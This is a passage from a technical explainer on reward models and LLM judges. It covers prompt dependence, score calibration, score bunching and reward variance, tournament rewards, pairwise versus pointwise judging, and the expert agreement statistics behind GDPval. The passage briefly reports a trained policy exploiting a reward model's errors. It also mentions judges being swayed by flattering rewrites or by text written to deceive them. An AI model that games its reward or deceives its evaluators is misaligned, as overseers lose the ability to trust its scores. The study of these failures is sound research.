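GPT-5-mini recovers only about half of the possible gain, even though its overall correlation of 0.84 would satisfy most developers. That result shows how well a cheap judge imitates a stronger one, not how well it agrees with people. In the other rows, Landesberg uses the supplied reference scores without rebuilding them from human votes, so those scores are also an imperfect measure of quality.

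Part of GPT-5's low recovery comes from ties, because it gave both responses the same score in two thirds of the pairs. The gap between the overall and within-prompt correlations also depends on the data. On a set of mathematics problems, where only 30% of the variance in correctness comes from differences between prompts, the overall correlation was 0.38 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.30.

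Rescaling a judge's scores doesn't help it choose among responses. Landesberg fitted an increasing function that brought each judge's scores closer to the reference. This raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged, since an increasing function can't reverse the order of two responses.

### Do reward models read the prompt?

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that most response pairs appear with only one prompt, so a reward model can also do well in training by widening the gap between winner and loser without using the prompt. They split the reward into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the response, and a prompt-related part, which depends on both. Unlike a prompt offset, the prompt-free part can differ between two responses to the same prompt, so it affects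 their ranking.

Suppose a reward model scores "Wellington" 3 points above "Auckland" when the prompt is a question about New Zealand's capital, and 1 point above it when the question is about the country's largest city. If both prompts are equally likely, the prompt-free gap is 2, and the prompt-related gaps are +1 and −1. The question affects the scores, but the prompt-free gap is large enough that "Wellington" still scores higher on the second question, where the correct answer is "Auckland".

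In general, Mao and colleagues look for the prompt-free gap g that satisfies

average over prompts of σ(d(x) − g) = 1/2

where d(x) is the score gap under prompt x. Once g is removed, the model has no preference between the two responses on average. Prompts that are more likely to have produced both responses count for more. In the example, σ(3 − 2) and σ(1 − 2) are 0.73 and 0.27, which average 1/2.

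They also replaced the prompts in two training datasets with randomly chosen ones and rescored the same response pairs. For QRM-Llama3-8B, a leading reward model at the time, the score gaps within pairs stayed close to their original values on average.

This is weak evidence that the model ignores the prompt, because a random prompt usually makes both responses irrelevant. If both lose 5 points for the mismatch, the gap between them stays the same even though the prompt affected both scores. It is also reasonable for some of the preference not to depend on the prompt, because a clear, accurate response is better than a garbled one under almost any prompt.

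*Poolwise* avoids the cancellation by measuring each response's score separately. When responses were paired with a random wrong prompt, their scores fell by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations across the six reward models. A response scored higher with its own prompt than with all four wrong ones 88% to 99% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The scores therefore do reflect whether a response has anything to do with the prompt. They fell less, by 1.1 to 2.6 standard deviations, when the wrong prompt was about a related task.

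For mathematics reward models, by contrast, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* that deleting the question changed a solution's score less than substituting another question or altering the numbers in the original. When they used one of these models to choose the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy on four tests rose from 64.4% to 66.5% with the question included and to 66.1% without it.

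A written solution usually restates enough of the problem for a model to check whether the steps fit together, so leaving out the question makes little difference. The model may also give a high score to a sound solution to the wrong problem, although its sensitivity to altered numbers suggests that it detects some of these. The models in this study were trained on solutions labeled correct or incorrect, so the results may not apply to models trained on preference pairs.

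The hardest of these tests keeps the responses fixed and changes the prompt so that a different response is best. For each task in *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), language models wrote four responses in different styles, then a prompt to suit each one. For example, when the task is to define armed robbery, a short, formal response suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one suits a request for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop.

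A scorer that ignored the prompt would always rank the four responses the same way, so it would pick the right response for exactly 25% of prompts and get 50% of the pairs right. Of the 24 reward models and judges that Zhou and Li tested, the best picked the right response 49.3% of the time, and the highest accuracy on pairs was 70.0%. These models clearly use the prompt, but they often misjudge which response fits it.

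The pair result is from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which in *Poolwise* identified the prompt a response was written for among random ones 99% of the time. Detecting an off-topic response is evidently much easier than detecting one whose style is wrong for the reader. Some of the errors may come from the benchmark, because language models wrote the prompts and people checked only a fifth of the tasks.

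Training can make reward models depend more on the prompt. Mao and colleagues split the reward into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that doesn't. They postpone training on pairs where the prompt-free part strongly favours the winning response, and train on the other pairs first. On a dataset they built so that the longer response won 80% of the time, this method raised a small model's average on RewardBench from 50.6 to 55.8. With 300,000 ordinary pairs, an eight-billion-parameter model improved from 72 to 82. They don't use the prompt-related part as a score on its own, because the two parts may not simply add up to the full reward in every reward model.

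### Putting scores on a common scale

Better-calibrated preference probabilities wouldn't make scores comparable across prompts. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) call a model calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often each outcome occurs, so that responses it gives an 80% chance of winning win 80% of the time. They found that better-calibrated reward models also tend to have higher benchmark accuracy, though the match isn't perfect. But adding the same amount to every score for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so a perfectly calibrated reward model can still have score levels that vary arbitrarily between prompts.

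Simple corrections have not helped much either. *Poolwise* fitted several formulas that predict a response's rating from its score and the average score of the 12 reference responses. None clearly selected better responses than the raw scores did. A fixed threshold also transferred badly between datasets. For five of the six reward models, a threshold that kept 30% of one half of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% of HelpSteer2.

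A more promising approach is to ask the same absolute questions about every response. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, did this for search results. A language model first compared the documents found for each query, and a Bradley-Terry model turned the comparisons into scores. The language model then checked every document against five yes-or-no criteria, from "is the topic related?" to "is the treatment thorough?". The method adjusts the scores for each query so that they predict these answers:

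adjusted score = τ × original score + α

P(document meets criterion) = σ(γ × (adjusted score − β))

Each query has its own offset α and scale τ, while each criterion has a difficulty β and sharpness γ that are the same for all queries. For the criterion that a document directly answers the query, β is 0.71 and γ is 1.16. For any query, a document with an adjusted score of 0.71 therefore has a 50% chance of meeting this criterion, and one with a score of 2.71 has a 91% chance.

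Since τ is positive, the ranking within each query stays the same. τ varied about threefold between queries, so the same gap in the original scores could mean a much larger difference in relevance for one query than for another, and correcting the offset alone would not fix this.

Schmidt and colleagues compared the results with grades from 46 people who couldn't see the scores. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.54 to 0.80 after the adjustment.

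They tested the method only on search, where every document is judged by how well it answers a query. Chatbot prompts are more varied, and it would be harder to write criteria that apply equally to a question about a capital city and a request for a story.

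## Why do scores bunch together when the responses are all good or all bad?

Scores bunch together when the responses differ by less than the scorer can reliably detect, or when they are all too good or too bad for its scale to separate. If a teacher marks essays out of three and every essay deserves a three, the teacher can't use the marks to tell which essay is best. The same thing happens when a judge gives 0.9 out of 1 to nearly everything a strong language model writes, or when every attempt at a very hard problem scores 0.

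Score bunching appears when developers use a scorer, and it leaves almost no spread between the scores even if the responses differ. It is different from reward collapse, which arises during long training on rankings. Bunching can affect even a scorer that never trained on rankings, such as an LLM judge with a rubric (a list of written criteria).

### Slow learning from correctly ordered scores

Bunching slows reinforcement learning even when the scores are in perfect order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* using reward variance. For one prompt, this is the variance of the scores across the responses that the policy (the language model in training) would write. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two responses drawn at random from the policy. Likely responses count for more, so a large gap between two responses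 that the policy almost never writes adds almost nothing.

Suppose a policy writes response A half the time and response B the other half. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a reward variance of 0.16, while scores of 0.51 and 0.49 give 0.0001. Both sets of scores put A first, but they teach the policy at very different speeds. If p is the chance that the policy writes A, the average reward rises with the log-odds of A at a rate of

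p(1 − p) × (r(A) − r(B))

This is 0.2 for the wide gap and 0.005 for the narrow one, so a training step moves the policy 40 times less.

Razin and colleagues' theorem puts a lower limit on training time. Let V be the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts, with all scores between −1 and 1. For the average reward on a prompt to rise by γ, the training time t has to satisfy

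t ≥ C / V^(1/3), where C = min(1 − e^(−γ/9), 1 − e^(−7/(3β))) / (8L²J²)

Here β is the weight of the penalty for straying from the original model, L is the maximum length of a response, and J measures how strongly the network's outputs react to changes in its parameters. In the example, V falls by a factor of 1,600, so the minimum time grows about twelvefold if C stays the same. This minimum applies to any measure of reward, including the true quality of the responses. Earlier work had shown that low variance makes the gradient small. The new proof shows that the gradient also can't grow quickly, so it stays small for a long time.

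The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small training steps. It also gives only a minimum, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

Razin and colleagues prove that, for any starting policy, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow if the model gives nearly equal scores to all the responses the policy is likely to produce. They also prove that training can be fast with a reward model that orders almost every pair wrongly, as long as it gives a high score to one good response that the policy already produces occasionally. The proof covers only a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each possible response.

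Which reward model is best also depends on the policy being trained. For example, a reward model that gives high scores only to stories with a twist can help train a policy that writes a twist in one story out of five. But if a policy never writes a twist, all its stories get the same low score, so it has nothing to learn from.

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model. They treated the scores of ArmoRM, a reward model, as the truth and trained five new reward models on its preferences. The five differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy's own responses rather than other models'. A sixth reward model ranked responses exactly as ArmoRM did but gave them scores closer together. The table shows some of these models, with all scores put on the same overall scale.

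| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other models' responses only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

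The policy improved much more slowly with the squeezed scores than with less accurate reward models. In the first couple of epochs, one of the new reward models raised the true reward faster than ArmoRM did. With longer training, the new model's benefit levelled off sooner and could reverse as the policy learned to exploit that model's errors.

Across the six reward models, the rise in true reward after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. Six models is a small sample, and the negative correlation is due in large part to one model that the researchers built to be accurate but to raise true reward slowly.

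In another experiment, they trained several language models with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed from one language model to another. The reward model that was least accurate on RewardBench had the highest variance for every language model. It produced the largest rise in its own score but not the largest rise in true reward, so variance without accuracy doesn't help. The dependence on the language model may also partly explain why Malik and colleagues found that some reward models with high benchmark scores hardly helped language models from a different family.

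Best-of-n sampling doesn't have this problem, because a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for it however small the gaps are.

### Rescaling amplifies the noise

If developers multiplied all the scores by 10, the variance would be 100 times larger, but the random errors in the learning signal would also be 10 times larger. In Razin and colleagues' preliminary experiments, stretching the scores didn't change the pattern of results.

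GRPO automatically stretches scores when it divides by the group's standard deviation. If a judge scores four responses between 0.80 and 0.83, then scores them again and gives the same four numbers in a different order, GRPO stretches the scores by the same amount both times.

| Response | First score | Learning signal | Second score | Learning signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | −1.34 | 0.83 | +1.34 |
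| B | 0.81 | −0.45 | 0.80 | −1.34 |
| C | 0.82 | +0.45 | 0.82 | +0.45 |
| D | 0.83 | +1.34 | 0.81 | −0.45 |

The average is 0.815 and the standard deviation is 0.011, so a score of 0.83 becomes 0.015 / 0.011, or about +1.34. Scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 would give the same four signals. Training makes response A much less likely after the first scoring and much more likely after the second.

If the true qualities range from 0.80 to 0.83 and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the judge puts neighbouring responses in the wrong order 36% of the time, and the best and worst in the wrong order 14% of the time. If the true qualities ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, the same errors would almost never change the order.

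*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps. As an agent improves, its attempts at a task become more alike, and a judge that scores each attempt separately gives them scores in a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 0.9. The paper calls this discriminative collapse. When the judge repeatedly scored each attempt at one example query, the scores for a single attempt varied about as much as the scores for different attempts. One query can't show how common this is, but the growing similarity of attempts suggests that the problem gets worse as training succeeds.

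When all the scores in a group are identical, there are no differences to amplify, so every training signal is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

### Reports that all pass or all lose

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *QUEST* that scores bunched at both ends of the scale. They were training agents to search the web and write long reports with citations, and needed a reward for open-ended tasks.

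Xie and colleagues began with pointwise scoring, in which a judge marked each criterion in a rubric as not satisfied (0), partially satisfied (0.5) or satisfied (1). The total was about 1 in roughly half of all cases. They suspect that the judge gave generous scores because it had nothing to compare the report with.

Normalising scores that bunch together can exaggerate trivial faults. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, and seven of eight reports satisfy them all. The eighth report satisfies nine criteria and half of the tenth, so it scores 0.95. After normalisation, its learning signal is −2.65, the same as if it had scored 0.

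For each task, the judge compared the agent's report with one written by a stronger teacher model. The agent's report scored 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Early in training, the agent's reports were consistently worse than the teacher's, so nearly all of them scored 0, whether they were almost as good or much worse.

The final design keeps the comparison but replaces the verdict with numbers:

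1. The judge reads the agent's report and a reference report side by side.
2. It gives each report a score from 0 to 10 on every criterion.
3. A weighted average turns these into one total per report, between 0 and 1.
4. The agent's total, divided by the sum of the two totals, gives a ratio. A ratio of 0.5 means that the reports are equally good.
5. A ratio of at least 0.5 earns a reward of 1. Ratios from 0.475, 0.45 and 0.425 earn 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and anything lower earns 0.

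If the reference report has a total of 0.80, for example, these are the results:

| Agent's total | Ratio | Reward | Reward under win, tie or lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.385 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.429 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.467 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.484 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.5 |

The five levels make the reward less sensitive to small fluctuations in the judge's scores, except near a boundary. They also limit the range of totals over which the reward changes. With this reference, every total below about 0.59 earns 0 and every total of 0.80 or more earns 1. Once an agent regularly beats the reference, its rewards will bunch at the top again, and the developer will need a better reference.

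The design needs one side-by-side evaluation per report. Rubric evaluations in QUEST took about four minutes on average and up to half an hour, so Xie and colleagues ran them in parallel with training.

Reinforcement learning substantially improved the agent's results on open-ended tasks. The largest model scored 48.2 on DeepResearch Bench, a test of research reports, compared with 47.0 for OpenAI's deep research system. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the scoring design, because the reward also included a check of citations and the rubrics used the same four broad criteria as DeepResearch Bench.

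Xie and colleagues also tried converting rubric scores into preference pairs and training the agent directly on the pairs, but this brought no improvement. A pair built from two noisy scores is no more reliable than the scores, and the researchers suggest that small differences in rubric scores may not reflect real differences in quality.

### Tournaments among a policy's own responses

Zhang and colleagues compare the policy's responses to a prompt with each other, which avoids the problem of a reference that is too strong or too weak. Their judge reads two attempts together, including the reasoning and tool use, and scores both. It then scores them again in reverse order, and the attempt with the higher total score wins.

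Comparing every attempt with every other takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons for N attempts, which quickly becomes expensive. Their preferred method is a knockout tournament with seeding:

1. The policy writes one attempt by always choosing the most likely next word, and the other N − 1 with some randomness.
2. The judge compares each of the others with that first attempt. The scores give a provisional ranking.
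3. The tournament pairs the top attempt with the bottom one, the second with the second from bottom, and so on. Winners advance and losers drop out.
4. Attempts that last longer rank higher. Average scores from earlier comparisons separate those that drop out in the same round.
5. The best attempt gets a reward of 1, the worst gets 0, and the others get evenly spaced rewards in between. The algorithm then normalises these as in GRPO.

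Steps 2 and 3 each take N − 1 comparisons. The seeding matters because in a random draw, two excellent attempts could meet in the first round, and the loser would get a low rank.

The researchers tested five formats by training an eight-billion-parameter model to plan trips, with eight attempts per prompt. The win rate is how often two LLM judges preferred the model's plan to one from a strong commercial model, leaving out ties. Before reinforcement learning, the model's win rate was 16.4%.

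| Format | Comparisons for 8 attempts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt against one fixed attempt | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system, which pairs attempts with equal records | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination with a random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every attempt against every other | 28 | 32.9% |

With only 250 test tasks, the margin of error is about 6 points, so the differences among the top three formats could easily be chance. The seeded knockout needs fewer comparisons than comparing every pair, and the number grows more slowly as attempts are added. For 16 attempts, it needs 30 comparisons instead of 120. The judge reads each pair in both orders, so the knockout takes 60 calls, compared with 16 for pointwise scoring.

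With 16 attempts, the win rate rose to 41.8%. GRPO with pointwise scores from the same judge model reached 16.4%, no better than before reinforcement learning. On three tests of open-ended writing, ArenaRL averaged 80.3 and GRPO 73.6. On research reports, ArenaRL's win rate was 64.3% and GRPO's was 25.2%, but these rates count only the tasks on which the model produced a valid report. ArenaRL did so on 99% of tasks and GRPO on 17%.

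Pairwise comparison accounts for only part of these gains. The pointwise judge was given only the final answers, while ArenaRL's judge was also given the reasoning and tool use. Qwen3-Max was the judge during training and one of the two judges in the travel and research evaluations, so the policy may have learned its preferences. LLM and human evaluations agreed in 73.9% of cases, which suggests that much of the improvement is real.

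A tournament also doesn't recover how far apart the responses are in quality. For four attempts, the rewards are always 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, which normalise to the same ±1.34 and ±0.45 as scores of 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83. Four equally good travel plans get these values, and so do one excellent plan and three useless ones. A tournament builds in the fixed spread that reward collapse produces by accident. It therefore helps only if the judge orders responses more reliably by comparing them than by scoring them one at a time.

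### Prompts with mixed results

Another remedy is to keep the same scorer and choose prompts on which the policy's responses differ in quality. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the policy is right with probability p, the reward variance is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the policy is right half the time, 0.01 when it is right 99% of the time, and zero when it is always right or always wrong.

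Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this approach for science questions. They had a 32-billion-parameter model attempt each question eight times and discarded 413,000 questions that it solved every time. They then trained a four-billion-parameter model, starting with questions that the larger model had solved six or seven times and holding back the harder ones. When the small model's success rate on a question passed 90%, they replaced that question with the easiest one still held back.

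Dropping prompts whose responses get similar scores works best when a success rate is meaningful. A request for a story has no such rate, and the stories may get similar scores because they are equally good or because the judge can't tell them apart. Dropping the prompt makes sense if the stories are equally good, but it wastes a usable prompt if the judge is missing real differences.

### Does comparison make a judge more accurate?

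*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that models were much more accurate when they compared two responses than when they scored each one separately. Its benchmark has 3,725 pairs of responses in text, images, video, audio and 3D, each with a written criterion and a human label. Six general models judged the pairs both ways. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, was right 66.6% of the time when comparing responses and 37.6% when scoring them separately. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 71.6% and 53.3%, and the other four models had gaps of 18 to 20 points.

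The pairwise figures match the average of two tests, one that includes pairs people labelled as ties and one that excludes them. Random guessing would average about 42% over the two. If the pointwise figures are the same kind of average, Gemma's 37.6% is worse than guessing, and bunching is a likely reason. Two equal scores count as a tie, which is wrong whenever people preferred one of the responses. Much of the gap may come from tied scores rather than from pairs that the pointwise judge ranked in the wrong order.

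Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found the opposite weakness in pairwise judges. They showed four open models pairs of chatbot responses, then rewrote the response each model hadn't preferred to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts. When the models compared the two responses directly, they switched to the rewritten one about 35% of the time. When they scored each response separately from 1 to 7, their preference changed only 9% of the time.

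They also tested responses that followed the same formatting instructions equally well but differed in tone or wording. Pointwise judges gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, while pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, even though the prompt allowed ties. A pairwise judge that picks a winner between equally good responses has to base its choice on some other difference, such as tone, which is easy to detect.

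Bunching may explain some of the pointwise judges' stability, since a judge that gives nearly everything a 6 won't change its scores because of tone. But Tripathi and colleagues also tested pairs in which one response broke one, two or three instructions. When the worse response sounded more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially if it broke only one or two instructions, while pointwise accuracy hardly changed. The instructions were formatting rules, which are easy to check, so this result may not hold for subtle differences between two travel plans.

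*J1* (2025) trained judges to reason before deciding and compared pairwise and pointwise versions. Even after training to reduce the problem, the best pairwise judge gave inconsistent results on up to 20% of pairs when the order of the responses changed. A pointwise judge scores each response separately, so order can't affect it, and training reduced its ties to as few as 9% of pairs. The pointwise version was more accurate when a pairwise verdict had to be right in both orders to count. Training can therefore remove much of the disadvantage that pointwise scoring has with untrained judges.

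But order also affects pointwise judges when they use a rubric. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) showed that judges favour score options at certain positions in the list, and that the order of the criteria also shifts the scores. Averaging over a few random orders reduced the error for most models, but it improved agreement with people mainly for models with a strong bias.

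Pairwise judges can also give circular verdicts, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, which makes a tournament's result depend on which responses are paired. Tripathi and colleagues found circular preferences in 10.8% of samples with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge and in 7.6% with a 70-billion-parameter one. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that, because of these circular preferences, ranking N responses reliably may require comparing every pair. The same paper cites evidence that pointwise judges are easier to fool than pairwise ones with text written to deceive them.

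A developer can check for bunching before running comparisons by scoring the same responses several times, as Zhang and colleagues did. If repeated scores for one response vary as much as the scores for different responses, normalised rewards will be mostly noise. The developer can then run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the responses. If the verdicts often change, the responses may be equally good, in which case a tournament would only turn chance differences into full-sized learning signals.

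## What do experts' pairwise comparisons of professional work measure?

Experts' pairwise comparisons of professional work measure which piece people in the field would rather have, not whether either piece is good enough to use or how much damage its worst mistake could do. Experts also often disagree about which piece is better, for reasons that range from missed details to differences in taste. GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, illustrates these points.

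### How experts grade GDPval

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in fields such as law, nursing and real estate. They chose nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US gross domestic product, then selected the occupations in each sector with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. The professionals who wrote the tasks had 14 years of experience on average. Each task includes a request, usually with reference files, and a deliverable that a professional produced in response, such as a report or spreadsheet.

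OpenAI released 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation, and used these for the human grading. Each task takes a professional nearly seven hours on average. To grade a task, an expert from the same occupation reads the request and the files, ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables, and explains the ranking in writing. Each comparison takes over an hour. Each AI model attempted each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 grades per model, or about a year of full-time work for one person at an hour per grade.

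The experts didn't know which deliverables came from a model, but they could sometimes guess. The researchers removed model names from the file names but didn't change the style of the deliverables. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of comparisons with professionals and Claude Opus 4.7 won or tied 80.3%, compared with 47.6% for the best model in the 2025 paper. A model as good as the professionals would score above 50% on this measure, because every tie counts as a success for the model. If experts declared a tie 20% of the time, for example, such a model would win 40% of comparisons and tie 20%, for a total of 60%.

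### What does 71% agreement mean?

Experts who graded the same deliverable agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, by a measure that gives partial credit for ties. A verdict H is 1 if the expert prefers the model's work, 0 if the expert prefers the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two experts with verdicts H₁ and H₂,

agreement = average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Agreement counts as 1 when two experts give the same verdict, 0.5 when one declares a tie and the other has a preference, and 0 when they have opposite preferences. Suppose two experts judge the same ten comparisons. They give the same verdict on six, only one of them declares a tie on two, and they have opposite preferences on the other two. Their agreement is (6 + 1 + 0) / 10, or 70%, although they gave the same verdict only 60% of the time.

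Experts who graded at random would also agree fairly often. If they never declared ties and chose each side half the time, they would agree 50% of the time. If a win, a tie and a loss were equally likely, there would be nine equally likely combinations of two verdicts. Three are identical, four pair a tie with a preference, and two are opposites, so the agreement would be (3 + 4 × 0.5) / 9, or about 56%. In general, if random graders declare a tie with probability t and split the rest evenly, they agree at a rate of

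1/2 + t²/2

The observed 71% agreement is therefore 42% of the way from chance to perfect if random graders never declare ties, and 34% if they choose each of the three verdicts equally often.

Chance agreement is even higher when one side usually wins. GPT-4o, an older model, beat the professionals in only 12.5% of its comparisons. If two experts each chose GPT-4o's work 12.5% of the time and the professional's work otherwise, without reading either, they would agree on 0.125² + 0.875² = 78% of the deliverables. Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the weaker models, and they explain that experts can more easily tell these models' work from a professional's. Some of the higher agreement may also come from chance. They didn't use Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that subtracts chance agreement, because their verdicts are ordered, with a tie in the middle. But a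 weighted version of kappa can handle ordered verdicts.

The figure could also come from very different kinds of disagreement. Leaving ties aside, suppose every comparison has a right answer and each expert independently finds it about 82% of the time. Two experts then agree in 0.82² + 0.18² of cases, or about 71%. They would also agree 71% of the time if 42% of comparisons were so clear that everyone agreed and the other 58% were so close that experts chose at random (0.42 + 0.58 × 0.5). Adding graders would help in the first case, where a majority of three would be right about 92% of the time, but not in the second, where the majority's choice on a close comparison would still be random.

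Three graders per deliverable, as in GDPval, are too few to distinguish these two cases even in principle, because all three experts would agree on about 56% of the deliverables in both. Telling the cases apart requires at least four graders, or asking the same expert to grade the same work again some weeks later.

If the disagreement is random error, it also pulls win rates towards 50%. If experts picked the better work 82% of the time, a model whose work was always better would win only 82% of its comparisons. This wouldn't usually change the order of two models, but it would make the gap between them look smaller than it is.

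### What a win leaves out

Patwardhan and colleagues took GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a professional's and asked other experts how bad they were. The third share below is the remainder after subtracting the reported shares from 100%.

| Rating | Meaning | Share of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis | About 3% |
| Bad | Not fit for use, but not dangerous | About 26% |
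| Acceptable but subpar | Usable, though the professional's work was better | About 48% |
| Model better | The expert disagrees with the original verdict | About 23% |

A loss can therefore mean anything from a slightly less helpful report to advice that could injure someone. The 23% is further evidence that experts disagree, and it may be too low. Three of the four options meant agreeing that the professional's work was better, which could have encouraged experts to go along with the first verdict.

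GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so it lost at most 61%. If the ratings are typical, up to 18% of all its deliverables lost and were unfit for use, and up to 2% lost and were catastrophic. These figures leave out bad work that won. A deliverable can contain a serious error and still beat a worse one, or win because the expert missed the error. The experts in this follow-up rated only GPT-5's losing work, so their ratings don't show how often the professionals' own work was catastrophic.

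An answer can also win a comparison despite omitting something important. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work from a data-labelling company, describes a woman who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly answered that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax exclusion of up to $250,000. It failed to mention that she would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027, so she could lose the exclusion if the sale were long delayed. An expert might well prefer this answer to a vaguer one that leaves out the same deadline, and the recorded preference would not show that both answers had missed it.

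An AI system can win more comparisons than another and still do more harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital tests two AI systems that write instructions for patients going home. For 100 patients, experts compare each system's instructions with a doctor's. A minor fault, such as a missing phone number, costs $20 of a nurse's time, while a dangerous error, such as telling a patient to take ten times the right dose, costs $50,000.

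| Result for 100 patients | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Beats the doctor's instructions | 80 | 60 |
| Loses because of a minor fault | 17 | 40 |
| Loses because of a dangerous error | 3 | 0 |
| Total cost of faults and errors | $150,340 | $800 |

System A wins far more often but does nearly 200 times as much damage. It would still do more damage if an overdose were assumed to be much less harmful. System A has 23 fewer minor faults but three more dangerous errors, so it does more damage whenever a dangerous error is more than about eight times as harmful as a minor one.

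A reward model trained on these verdicts would have the same problem. The version missing the phone number and the version with the overdose are both labeled "loses", and experts would agree equally well about both. The Bradley-Terry loss would therefore not train the model to score the overdose version further below the doctor's instructions than the version missing the number.

The same omission affects OpenAI's estimate of how much money models could save. In one scenario, a professional asks GPT-5 for a deliverable, reviews it, and does the whole task again if the result isn't good enough. A professional working alone costs $361 per task, a review costs $86, and GPT-5 costs less than a dollar. Patwardhan and colleagues treat the 39% win rate as the chance that the professional can use the result, so the expected cost is

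$1 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 ≈ $307

This is a saving of about $54 per task. They acknowledge that the calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. If 1.8% of deliverables are catastrophic and reviewers miss one in ten of these, a catastrophic mistake gets through about once in 550 tasks. The saving disappears if such a mistake costs more than about $30,000 on average. A badly formatted slide deck would rarely cost that much, but a wrong diagnosis or a faulty contract could well do so.

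### Better than whom?

Whether a model wins also depends on whose work it is compared with. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports a study by Mercor, a company that hires experts to train and test AI models. Twelve junior accountants worked on simplified accounting tasks, and their accuracy ranged from 0% to about 90%, averaging about 37%. A model with 60% accuracy would be far more accurate than the average accountant in this group but far less accurate than the best. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts, so it would have won against any of the twelve.

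GDPval sets a higher standard, since it let fewer than 10% of the professionals who applied contribute tasks. But each task usually has only one professional's work to compare with. That professional also designed the task, and may have known things about the situation that the request doesn't mention. Reviewers checked that another member of the occupation could complete the task from the information provided, which should limit this advantage.

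Comparisons among models leave out the professional. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gave results on GDPval-AA v2, a variant of the test, as Elo ratings, the system used in chess. GPT-5.6 Sol had 1,748 points and GPT-5.5 had 1,494. Elo ratings follow the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, where a lead of d points gives a 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) chance of winning. GPT-5.6 Sol's 254-point lead means it should win about 81% of comparisons with GPT-5.5. Adding 500 points to every model's rating wouldn't change that prediction, so a client can't tell from the ratings whether either model's work is fit to use.

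### How far are experts a ground truth?

Experts can be wrong even when a question has one right answer. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for unpublished problems from current research, with solutions that are easy to check but hard to guess. A typical problem takes a world expert about a day or less to solve. The researchers tested AI agents on 50 of these problems and marked nearly all the answers by comparing numbers, which doesn't depend on taste.

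GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, but several of its correct answers were at first marked wrong. Checking with the physicists revealed subtle errors in the original solutions, and once the physicists corrected them, Astra's answer was right in each of these cases. A reward model trained on the original marks would have learned to penalise these correct answers.

The stronger a model is, the weaker the evidence that it is wrong when it disagrees with an expert. Suppose an expert is wrong on 5% of problems and a model on 2%, and their errors are independent. Only the expert is wrong on 0.05 × 0.98 = 4.9% of problems, and only the model is wrong on 0.95 × 0.02 = 1.9%. When exactly one of them is wrong, the expert is the one who is wrong about 72% of the time. If the model's error rate were 30%, that share would fall to about 11%.

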